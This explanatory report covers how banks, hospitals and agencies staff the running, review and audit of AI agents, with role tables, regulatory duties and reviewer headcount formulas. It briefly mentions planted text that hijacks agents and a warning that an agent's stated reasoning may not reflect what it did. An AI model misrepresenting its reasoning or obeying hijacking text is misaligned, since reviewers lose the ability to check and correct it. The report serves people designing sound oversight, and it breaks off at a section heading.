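# Staffing and training people to run, oversee and audit AI agents in banking, healthcare and government

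## What it takes to run, oversee and audit an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. It can look up and change records, send letters and move money. Banks, hospitals and public agencies have begun to give agents work that accountable staff used to do, and this creates new jobs. People have to set the agent up and keep it running, check what it does, stop it when it goes wrong, and later examine whether the agent and the oversight of it worked. How many people that takes and what they need to know depend a good deal on what the agent is allowed to do.

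### Agents, chatbots and scoring models

Most agents now entering offices run on a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, describes how an agent works as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Under the paper's definition, a system without this loop is not an agent. Software around the model, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns the model's output into real actions and feeds the results back in. The harness can also include approval checkpoints, where the agent waits until a person agrees.

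A chatbot without tools only produces text. If it misstates a bank's refund policy, the mistake does damage once someone believes it and acts on it. A scoring model is narrower. It might take the details of a card payment and estimate how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, and a clerk or a fixed rule then acts on that estimate. An agent acts on its own output unless someone adds a check. It has permissions, such as a login to the case system or the right to issue a refund, and it can use tools to make a chain of changes before anyone reviews them. Each step also feeds the next, so an early misreading can affect everything that follows.

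An LLM that serves as a chatbot can become an agent if someone connects it to a payments system. Anyone judging how much oversight a system needs should therefore ask what it has permission to do before asking which model it runs on. The deployer is responsible for this judgement, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work, as distinct from the company that built it.

### A payment dispute from start to finish

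In an invented example, a large bank runs an agent that handles payment disputes, in which a customer says a charge on an account is wrong. The agent may refund up to £200 without asking anyone. Its early steps are close to what banks already use agents for. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes an agent at the US bank BNY that can read a client's email about an unsettled transfer and pull the records.

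An operator configures the agent, runs it and stops it when necessary. Before the first claim arrives, the operator has written the agent's instructions, granted its logins and set the £200 limit. Testers from outside the disputes team have also run it on old disputes with known outcomes to find out where it fails. Then a customer writes to complain that a hotel charged her £140 twice.

1. The agent reads the claim and sorts it as a suspected duplicate charge. No person sees the case yet. The operator sees only totals, such as how many claims have come in and how many are stuck.
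2. It gathers records: the card transactions, the booking confirmation that the customer attached, her earlier disputes. Each look-up depends on a permission that the operator granted and can withdraw.
3. It decides. There are two equal charges and one booking, so it concludes that the hotel charged twice. Had the records conflicted, or had the letter hinted at a scam, the agent should have passed the case to a person to decide. The share of cases or actions that goes to a person in this way is the escalation rate.
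4. It refunds the £140, and nobody approves the payment because the sum is under the limit. For a £900 claim the agent would prepare the refund and wait for a reviewer, a person who checks its proposed or completed actions and can approve, correct or reject them.
5. It writes to the customer and closes the case. The next day a reviewer reads a sample of closed cases, and can reopen this one.
6. Some months later an auditor picks out a number of closed disputes, this one among them, and tries to reconstruct from the records what happened and who allowed it.

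Suppose the customer had stayed two nights at £140 each but attached a confirmation for only the first. The agent still finds two charges and one booking, so it pays the refund and sends a courteous, well-written letter. A reviewer who reads only the letter will pass it. To catch the mistaken refund, the reviewer has to open the transaction record and consider what the agent failed to look for. The agent may repeat the mistake for every two-night stay until someone notices the pattern.

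When someone does notice a problem, the operator can halt a single case, withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds while it goes on drafting letters, or, as the strongest measure, switch it off. None of these recovers money already paid, so somebody has to find the affected cases and correct them. Claims keep arriving in the meantime, so the bank also needs staff who can still settle disputes by hand. Such staff become scarcer the longer the agent runs well because of deskilling, the loss of a skill through relying on a machine to exercise it.

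### The jobs around the agent

The example contains four kinds of work that are easy to confuse. Operation is configuring, running and stopping the agent. Oversight is checking its actual work, with the power to intervene. Validation is independent testing of whether the system works as intended and what its limits are, which is what the testers did with the old disputes. Audit covers more than the other three, because an auditor also examines whether the operators, reviewers and testers did their jobs and whether anyone can prove it.

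Proof depends on the audit trail, a record of the agent's inputs, actions, permissions and human approvals that lets someone reconstruct events. For the hotel refund, it would include the claim, every record the agent opened, the instructions in force that day and the permission that allowed it to pay. Without these, an auditor would have the letter and the changed account balance but could explain very little about either.

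Banks commonly divide this work into three lines of defence. The first is the business that takes the risk, here the disputes department with its operators and reviewers. The second is the risk and compliance staff who check the business, often including validators. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two. This division keeps people from checking their own work, but independence alone does not achieve much. Supervisors and risk managers use the phrase "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a system changed. A junior tester who spots the two-night fault but has no power to delay the launch has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing.

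There are two main ways to oversee an agent. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect, as with the £900 refund. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene, as with the £140 refund. The first can prevent a bad payment but takes reviewer time on every case. The second needs far fewer people for the same number of cases, but some errors will reach customers before anyone sees them. A bank can adjust the mix of the two by moving the refund limit, which changes the number of reviewers it needs.

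Having a person review an AI agent's work may add less safety than one would expect from the organisation chart. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. A reviewer who has just approved three hundred sound refunds will find it hard to check the next one carefully. Managers can measure the problem in a given team with a seeded-error test, in which they place known mistakes among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

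There is little direct evidence yet on how people oversee agents at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents. They found that developers oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some took shortcuts, such as treating a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. But these were skilled users in well-resourced organisations, and the researchers expect other groups to find oversight harder. That seems right for a disputes team, which has no automatic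 test to run on a refund.

Capability is whether staff have the needed skills, and capacity is whether there are enough of them with enough time. A disputes team may know how to spot a bad refund but have only forty seconds to do it, which is a capacity problem that training will not fix. Hiring more people will not fix a lack of capability if none of them can read a transaction record.

### What makes a sector "regulated"

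In banking, healthcare and government, a named person or institution must answer for an agent's decision and show how it was made, which affects staffing. Many other businesses use agents without worrying much about this. An online shop, for example, could run the same dispute agent, occasionally refund the wrong people, and write off the loss. A bank that refuses a refund has to be able to explain the refusal to the customer and, if necessary, to its regulator, and it can't simply say that the agent decided.

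Naming someone accountable for AI is easier than ensuring they can explain what it did. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, summarised in Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% reported having an accountable person for their AI framework. Most also split accountability among three or more people or bodies. An accountable executive can answer for a particular refund issued by an agent only if more junior staff have the time and skill to reconstruct how it was decided. In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations specifically for firms deploying agents.

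### How capable agents are, and how widely organisations use them

Staffing has become pressing because agents can now take on much longer tasks than they could a year ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its results in August 2025. When METR added a newer model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

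According to METR, a 16-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. The tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria, so the figure does not show that an agent could work unattended in a bank for 16 hours. The horizon also requires only a 50% success rate, and a bank could not use a disputes agent that got half its cases wrong. The trend in horizons looks more reliable than their level. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

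Measurements of real use show the same trend on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that the longest uninterrupted sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than users give them. If so, an organisation can suddenly make its agents more independent just by loosening their permissions.

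AI agents' performance remains very uneven. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI studied how its own researchers use agents. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that these agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on actual work tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Reid and colleagues suggest that performance is uneven because agents do best where software can check the answer at once and struggle most where checking takes a qualified person's judgement. Much of the work in regulated sectors needs this kind of checking, and reviewers have to supply the judgement.

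Adoption figures need some care, because headlines mix AI of any sort with agents on trial and agents doing live work. For UK finance there is a recent count that separates them, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA. It drew 196 firms, of which 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results:

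| What firms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI of any kind (all respondents) | 86% |
| Have agents deployed | 80% |
| Plan to deploy agents within 12 months | 14% |
| Use agents to support human decisions | 80% |
| Have agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Have agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Have agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Use agents for automated customer communications | 16% |
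| Use or plan to use agents for sensitive steps such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes | 9% at most |

The 80% headline figure probably overstates how many firms use agents that act, since some of those agents may only advise. The 46% of firms whose agents act within rules is a closer measure. The hypothetical dispute agent, which pays refunds and settles customers' claims, belongs in the bottom row, so it goes beyond what nearly all of these firms do or plan to do in the coming year. The regulators also describe the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and firms with agents to report may have been more willing to fill in the long form.

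Other published figures use looser measures. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which draws on Reuters, covers pilots. A pilot reveals little about the staffing that live use will need, because it can run on a handful of cases with a project team watching each one. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that the ten largest Fortune 500 banks use its Claude models and that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude. These figures describe AI use in general, and the email figure alone does not establish whether an agent acts on any of the messages.

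In the UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, DIGIT reports, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. This gap matters for staffing because a small group can write a policy in a few weeks, while monitoring takes people every working day for as long as the system runs.

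## Deciding which roles are needed and what each must be able to do

The cross-sector rules on AI describe what the people around a system must be capable of, and leave each organisation to define the jobs. It works better to list what the agent does, and then work out what each action requires of people, than to start with job titles. A title such as "AI supervisor" doesn't specify what its holder has to catch or whether they can stop it.

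### What the rules ask of staff

The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that puts heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers organisations that use AI in their work ("deployers"), whatever the level of risk. Until July 2026, deployers had to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

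The new wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", whose recitals cite the burden of the old duty on smaller enterprises. Another law firm's briefing, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls the new duty an obligation of means, which requires a deployer to make an effort but not to reach a set result.

Even the softer version covers both staff and others who operate or use the system on the deployer's behalf, which would include contractors and outsourced reviewers. Deployers must also take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it affects, so giving everyone from the call centre to the board the same half-hour online course would be hard to justify. But overseeing an agent takes more than literacy, because a clerk can understand that AI makes mistakes and still approve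 a refund for a hotel stay that really did last two nights.

The stricter duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or decides who is eligible for public benefits, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The hypothetical disputes agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decides loan applications would be.

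Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. A reviewer who needs a manager's consent before rejecting anything arguably lacks that authority. I would be surprised if a regulator considered reviewers supported when they had no time to read the case, but neither article sets a qualification, a number of hours or a ratio of staff to cases. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so someone must be responsible for those tasks too.

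The Omnibus postponed both articles without changing their text. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a deployer that keeps rebuilding its agent can't rely on the exemption for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

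For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The European Union included Article 14 among the provisions that the Commission may limit this way, but left out Article 26. A hospital's duty to assign competent overseers therefore stands even if the manufacturer's design duties shrink. (Readers of the Act should also know that it uses "operator" for companies such as providers and deployers, and never for the person at the controls.)

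Singapore has guidance specifically for AI agents. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced the first version on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to version 1.5 in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework isn't law, but it goes further than the EU's text on what an overseer has to know. IMDA wants organisations to make sure that overseers have the domain expertise to judge the agent's actions, and to train them in the ways agents commonly fail, such as referring to an outdated policy. It also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. A reviewer therefore has to be able to read the underlying records.

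In one of the framework's case studies, the recruitment software company X0PA trains recruiters to expect its agents to misinterpret unusual career paths and to give less confident evaluations of candidates with little structured data. A person needs to know recruitment to use that warning.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is voluntary, and organisations can seek certification against it. Clause 7.2 requires an organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and to ensure that they have it through education, training or experience. Where they fall short, the organisation has to act and check whether the action worked. It also has to keep evidence of competence. An attendance list would help show "measures" under Article 4, but it is weak evidence that a particular reviewer can do a particular job. To follow the clause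 properly, the organisation first has to write down what each job requires.

### Working from the agent's actions to the jobs

IMDA lists features that make an agent riskier. Some increase the damage an error can do, such as access to sensitive data, the ability to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to reverse. Others make errors more likely, including the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, complicated tasks and contact with untrusted outside material.

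Dayos, an automation company in the framework's case studies, turned a similar list into a working method when it put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. For each type of request, it asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The answers sorted the requests into three tiers:

- The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A designated reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
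- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve it before anything happens.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes, so people do all of that work.

The tiers call for different people. A careful person can check a sample of password resets by following a clear procedure, but approving a diagnosis requires someone who could have made it themselves. Dayos sells the platform it describes, and its case study gives no error rates, so the study is better evidence for the method than for the result. I also doubt that access requests are fully reversible, as Dayos classifies them, because people can remember what they read after their access is withdrawn.

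Applied to the disputes agent, the method might give something like this:

| Agent's action | Can the bank undo it? | Harm if wrong | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a claim | Yes | Delay, or a scam victim in the wrong queue | Operator watches the queues; reviewer checks a sample |
| Open customer records | Not once private data has leaked | Breach of privacy | Access specialist restricts which records the agent can open |
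| Refund up to £200 | Partly, by reclaiming the money | Small loss, possibly repeated many times | Reviewer checks a sample afterwards |
| Refund more than £200 | Partly | Larger loss | Reviewer approves beforehand |
| Refuse a claim | Only if someone notices | Customer loses money and may give up | Reviewer approves beforehand |
| Send a letter | No | Bank misinforms a customer | Operator controls the wording; reviewer checks a sample |

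Somebody has to review refusals deliberately, because a customer who is wrongly refused in a confident letter may give up, and then no complaint reveals the mistake. This risk is easy to underrate because the bank can always pay later, which on paper makes refusals the most reversible action in the table.

Whether small refunds need human approval is harder to decide. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider human approval, which would mean a person reviewing every £140 refund. But it also describes an arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. Such a limit seems reasonable for refunds if someone watches for the same small error recurring.

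Once the bank has the list, it can ask who sets the permission for each action, approves it, monitors it, tests it, takes over when it goes wrong and answers for the result. If no one is named for one of these tasks, the bank has a staffing gap. Most names will appear more than once, and the tasks that repeatedly fall to the same person become a role.

### The roles and what each needs

Each of the eight roles below is a set of duties, and a large bank might have whole teams for some of them. Operators, reviewers, validators and auditors appeared earlier, and the other four are new. The accountable owner is the senior person who answers for the agent's results. The agent engineer builds and changes the software around the model. The security and access specialist controls what the agent can reach, and the incident lead takes charge when something goes wrong.

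| Role | Domain knowledge | Technical skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | What the service owes the people it serves, and which errors it cannot tolerate | Enough to question test results and incident reports | Approve, limit or end the agent's use, and fund the staff around it |
| Operator | The daily process and its exceptions | Set instructions and limits, read the monitoring screens, stop the agent | Pause the agent without asking first |
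| Reviewer | Enough to decide the case unaided | Trace a decision back to the source records; recognise common agent failures | Approve, correct or reject, and take a case away from the agent |
| Agent engineer | A working grasp of the process, with experts on call | Build the agent's tools, controls and logs | Change the agent, but only through an agreed release procedure |
| Evaluator or validator | Enough to write hard, realistic cases and know the right answers | Design tests, judge statistics, examine the agent's actions as well as its answers | Delay or block a launch |
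| Security and access specialist | Which records and actions are sensitive | Manage logins and permissions; defend against text planted to hijack the agent | Refuse or withdraw access |
| Incident lead | Who suffers from a failure, and whom to notify | Use logs to find every affected case | Halt the agent, call in staff and order corrections |
| Auditor | The rules and controls that apply | Reconstruct events from the audit trail | See all records, question anyone and report outside the management line |

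The demanding requirement for a reviewer is domain knowledge. The dangerous cases are those in which the agent gets the difficult part wrong but writes it up well, and a reviewer who couldn't have decided the case has little to check the agent's version against. An organisation under cost pressure will still want to hire cheaper reviewers, on the theory that the agent has done the difficult part.

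Good design can lower the technical skill a reviewer needs, up to a point. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, explains a proposed computer command in plain language, including its side effects, before asking for approval. People who can't read the command can then review it, but they depend on the explanation being right, so someone who can read commands should check the explanations from time to time.

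The authority each role carries needs to be decided as carefully as the skills it requires. IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they hold themselves. In the disputes team, whoever sets the £200 limit should already have the power to approve £200 refunds. Managers often hand configuration to a technically confident junior, and this rule would stop that person from creating an agent with more spending power than they have.

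The framework also describes how the consultancy PwC in Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts internal reports among four groups. The owner of the use case is responsible for whether the system is appropriate and whether people oversee it properly. A technology risk team advises on controls, a central AI team builds and monitors the system, and the specialists who use the drafts review and approve them. This split seems sensible for a tool that only produces first drafts.

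A regulated deployer whose agents take actions would need roles beyond those PwC and IMDA list. Neither PwC's four groups nor the four in IMDA's general illustration include an auditor, and in IMDA's version the product team that builds the agent also tests it before launch. Both are illustrations, and IMDA acknowledges that organisations differ in structure, but a bank that copied either one would have nobody outside the project to provide effective challenge.

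### Which roles one person can hold

A rural clinic or a small council won't have eight people to spare. Nobody has tested which combinations are safe, as far as the cross-sector rules reveal, so the best guide is the old principle that people should not check their own work. It permits a fair amount of doubling up:

- The accountable owner can also lead on incidents, since both roles need the authority to stop the service.
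- The operator can do simple engineering work, such as rewording instructions, if someone else tests the change before it goes live.
- An experienced reviewer can also be the operator, provided that a colleague checks a sample of the cases they approved.
- A general IT security officer can look after the agent's access alongside everyone else's.

Some other roles should also be held by different people. The person who built or configured the agent should not validate it, because they will tend to test for the failures they already thought of. The accountable owner should not validate it either, because they have usually promised a launch date. Whoever wants a new permission for the agent should not grant it. An auditor must not hold any of the other roles, including validation, because an audit has to assess the quality of the validation.

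In a clinic with twelve staff, the practice manager might be both accountable owner and incident lead, and a senior nurse might be both operator and reviewer, with a doctor checking a sample of her decisions. The supplier would provide the engineer, and an IT contractor would control access. The clinic would have to get validation and audit from two different outside parties or from neighbouring clinics. The supplier's test results are useful evidence, but they aren't independent because the supplier built the agent.

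Small teams also struggle when the only reviewer is ill, because approvals pile up and colleagues will feel some pressure to let the agent carry on without approval. IMDA suggests that systems deny actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This is safe for refunds but less so for urgent referrals, where a stalled request can hurt a patient. A clinic needs a named deputy to approve urgent referrals, or staff who can make them by hand.

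### What overseers actually do

Anyone who writes a role table assumes that people will do the work as described. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose interviews with software developers were discussed earlier, describe in detail how four kinds of oversight worked in practice in July and August 2025. Most participants worked at Microsoft, but the few who didn't reported similar experiences.

*Control in advance* happens before the agent has a task. Some developers wrote standing instructions and set limits, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others just used the default settings. *Joint planning* means drafting a plan with the agent and breaking the job into small pieces, and sometimes the developer writes the crucial fragment. *Live monitoring* was rare, and most participants did not deliberately check the agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from rough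 cues, such as an unusually long run. Participants said the most about *later review*, in which they checked and corrected the finished work.

Later review was hard for reasons that have little to do with software. Participants found it slower to check work they hadn't produced themselves. When the agent fixed one thing, they felt they had to recheck everything in case it had changed something else. They also relied on passed tests, skimmed, or assumed the agent had followed its plan. They tended to defer to the agent on unfamiliar subjects, and one admitted having to trust the model about a software library they had never used.

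I expect all of this to apply to a nurse who checks an agent's discharge summaries or a caseworker who checks its benefit decisions. The deference in particular supports requiring strong domain knowledge, since a caseworker who has never decided a claim by hand is doing unfamiliar work all day.

The early forms of oversight carry over less well. Most of these developers could configure their agents, choose which tasks to delegate and split them into pieces small enough to check. They could also discard bad code before it reached anyone. A nurse typically gets an agent that other people configured, and she can't control how many patients arrive or in what order. She also can't experiment on patients the way a developer can experiment with code. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, she can correct each instance but may be unable to fix the cause.

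One developer in the study was in a similar position, working with an agent that another team had set up, and described having no say over the model. This will be the normal arrangement in hospitals and agencies. Reviewers there need a quick way to reach the operator, and the operator needs a duty to respond, or what reviewers learn will go unused. Frontline staff should also help write the agent's limits from the start. Joint planning might transfer to these settings better than expected. For example, a caseworker could plan with the agent which evidence to seek before it writes to a claimant, though this would add some time to each case.

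I would rely least on the finding about live monitoring. The developers gave their agents small, quick jobs, which made watching optional, as the researchers acknowledge. Agents can now do much longer jobs. An agent that spends a night rearranging hospital appointments needs someone on duty who can notice a problem and stop it. The study also relies on developers' self-reports, so we can't tell from it how many errors each kind of oversight caught.

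### Whether "agent supervisor" jobs are appearing

A widely repeated figure suggests that organisations are adding jobs to fill these roles. TechIntelPro's *Banks, Insurers Deploy AI Agents, Create New Supervisor Roles* (2025) reports that 48% of financial institutions are creating roles for employees to supervise AI agents.

The figure comes from the Capgemini Research Institute's *World Cloud Report* (2025), which surveyed 1,100 leaders of financial firms, 628 in banking and 472 in insurance, across 14 markets in June and July 2025. The sample is large, but the respondents were executives, including heads of cloud computing, who may know more about technology plans than about recruitment. Capgemini is also a consultancy, and the report advertises its platform for running AI agents in banks and insurers. The figure may still be right, but a survey from a company selling such a platform is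 likely to favour signs that agents are arriving fast.

The bigger problem is that "creating" a role may only mean planning one. According to TechIntelPro, the same research found that only 10% of firms had implemented agents at scale, while 80% were still at the stage of ideas or pilots. Even if every firm in that 10% was creating supervisor roles, at least 38 of the 48 percentage points, or nearly four in five of the firms in the headline figure, must come from firms without agents at scale. The headline of Capgemini's press release, *Banks and Insurers Deploy AI Agents to Fight Fraud and Process Applications*, refers only to "plans for new roles". In the report's roadmap, firms first train existing employees in agent supervision and introduce agent supervisors at a later stage.

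The survey also counts firms, so a bank that wrote one job description counts the same as one that hired two hundred people. Some of the work may be done outside the bank. Computer Weekly's *Two-thirds of finance firms use suppliers for AI agent development* draws on the same survey and reports that two-thirds of respondents work with outside partners for AI expertise and cloud platforms.

Job advertisements would be a better test, because a firm that advertises a post has usually budgeted for it. The 48% figure is not based on a count of advertisements. Searching by job title would turn up thousands of jobs unrelated to AI, because call centres have long had "agent supervisors" who supervise human agents, and insurers employ agents of their own. Researchers would have to read the duties in each advertisement, looking for tasks such as approving an AI system's actions or setting its permissions,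 and compare the numbers over several years.

Job advertisements would still miss people whose existing jobs change, who may well be most of the people taking on these roles. At PwC in Singapore, the specialists who use the report-drafting system also review its output. Similarly, a disputes clerk who starts checking an agent's refunds becomes a reviewer, though no vacancy was advertised.

Some newer evidence shows where firms look for skills, though it concerns AI in general. In Capgemini's (2026) survey of 750 senior executives at corporate and investment banks, large corporations and other financial institutions, 40% were looking to hire outside talent to strengthen their banks' AI capabilities, while only 23% were investing in retraining their own staff. Outside hiring makes sense for engineers and security specialists. For reviewers, retraining looks like the better priority, because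 most people who can decide a disputed payment or a benefit claim unaided already work for the organisation.

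## Working out how many reviewers are needed

A bank that retrains its disputes clerks as reviewers still has to decide how many of them to move. That depends on how much work the agent sends to people and how much time each person has for it:

> staff = (escalated cases × minutes each + sampled cases × minutes each) ÷ (60 × productive review hours per person per day × share of staff present)

The top half is the number of minutes of reviewing needed each day. The bottom half is the number of minutes one employee has for reviewing on an average day, after allowing for other duties and absence.

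Suppose a bank's disputes agent handles 20,000 cases a day. It escalates 8% of them, or 1,600, and a reviewer spends 6 minutes on each, which comes to 9,600 minutes. The agent closes the other 18,400 cases alone. Reviewers later check 1% of those, or 184 cases, at 10 minutes each, which adds 1,840 minutes and brings the total to 11,440. (A sampled case takes longer because nobody has flagged a problem, so the reviewer has to look for anything the agent missed.) Each person has 5.5 hours a day for reviewing and 80% of staff are present, so one employee supplies 60 × 5.5 × 0.8 = 264 minutes. Dividing 11,440 by 264 gives 43.3, so the bank needs 44 reviewers.

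Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different teams:

| Change | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| People have 4.5 review hours a day | 53 |
| Each escalated case takes 9 minutes | 62 |
| The agent escalates 16% of cases | 80 |
| Reviewers sample 10% of closed cases | 107 |

Escalated cases make up 84% of the work in the original example, so a mistake about the escalation rate is expensive.

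### Measuring the terms in a pilot

The escalation rate depends partly on the bank's rules and partly on how well the agent can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate the rate from trial cases with known answers. The researchers ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, which asked, for example, whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and any case below a chosen confidence level went to a person. The researchers used half of the cases to find the level that met an accuracy target with the least review, then tested that level on the other half.

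Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To raise accuracy to 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. With the disputes team's volumes and times, GPT-5.4 would require about 43 more reviewers than Sonnet 5, nearly as many as the whole team in the original example. A bank that compares agents only on accuracy would miss this difference in staffing.

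The result assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. Under that assumption, no amount of review can raise the combined accuracy above 90%, and even a target of 85% requires people to review more than nine cases in ten, whichever agent the hospital picks. The researchers also tested whether confidence levels that only just met a target on the first half of the cases would meet it on the second. Across the targets they tried, 46% did, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher. A bank should therefore plan to escalate more cases than the minimum that met the target in its pilot.

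The bank also has to convert the escalation rate into a number of cases at full volume. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a percentage does not define an operating policy without an expected number of cases for people to review. A pilot with 200 claims a day and an 8% escalation rate takes up about an hour and a half of one reviewer's day, which gives the bank little practice at running a team of 44.

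Minutes per case should be measured from opening the case to deciding it, including the time spent fetching records. The average has to be the mean, because a few very long cases can take up much of a day without changing the median. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording how long evidence takes to obtain, where reviewers stop checking, and how often they approve without opening the evidence. Those approvals lower the average and should not count as reviews.

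Reviewers' own estimates of how long they need are a poor guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault. It also cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Review times from such short runs will probably be too low for an agent that later takes fifty steps, because the reviewer has more to reconstruct.

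There is better evidence on speed from cervical screening, where laboratory staff called cytotechnologists examine slides of cells for signs of cancer. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research by Elsheikh and colleagues in which screening time fell from 5 minutes a slide to 3.7. Staff marked 8.3% of slides abnormal, down from 10.4%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. A similar cut in the disputes team, from 6 minutes to 4.4, would reduce the staffing figure from 44 to 34. This would look like a productivity gain because the formula would not show the extra errors. The bank therefore needs to run seeded-error tests alongside the timing.

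Productive hours are the hours people spend reviewing, excluding breaks, meetings, training and other duties. System logs can supply this figure. A year of the department's attendance records gives a better estimate of the share of staff present than the pilot does, because the pilot is too short to include much leave or a winter's sickness.

### Peaks, nights and deadlines

The formula describes an average day on which no case has a deadline. With 44 people for 43.3 people's work, the disputes team has less than 2% spare capacity. If Mondays bring 30% more cases, the bank needs 57 reviewers to finish Monday's work on Monday, or it can keep fewer and let some cases wait until Tuesday.

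The bank needs more reviewers if cases cannot wait long for a decision. Of the 44 employees, about 35 are present on a given day, and on an eight-hour shift about 24 of them are reviewing at any moment. Together they can decide 240 escalated cases an hour if they leave the sample checks for later. Suppose 40% of the day's escalations, 640 cases, arrive over two hours around lunchtime. By the end of the rush, 160 are still waiting, and the last customer in the queue waits about 40 minutes. That is fine for a £900 refund but far too slow for a payment that a customer is trying to make in a shop. To keep the longest wait in that rush to ten minutes, the bank would need to employ 54 reviewers instead of 44, even though the total amount of work is the same.

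Covering nights and weekends takes more staff even when hardly any cases come in. A week has 128 hours outside weekday office hours, and someone on a 40-hour week who is present 80% of the time covers 32 hours. Keeping one reviewer on duty throughout those 128 hours therefore takes four employees, or eight if nobody should work alone. An organisation that can't afford this has to decide what the agent may do while no reviewer is on duty.

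### What a daily sample can miss

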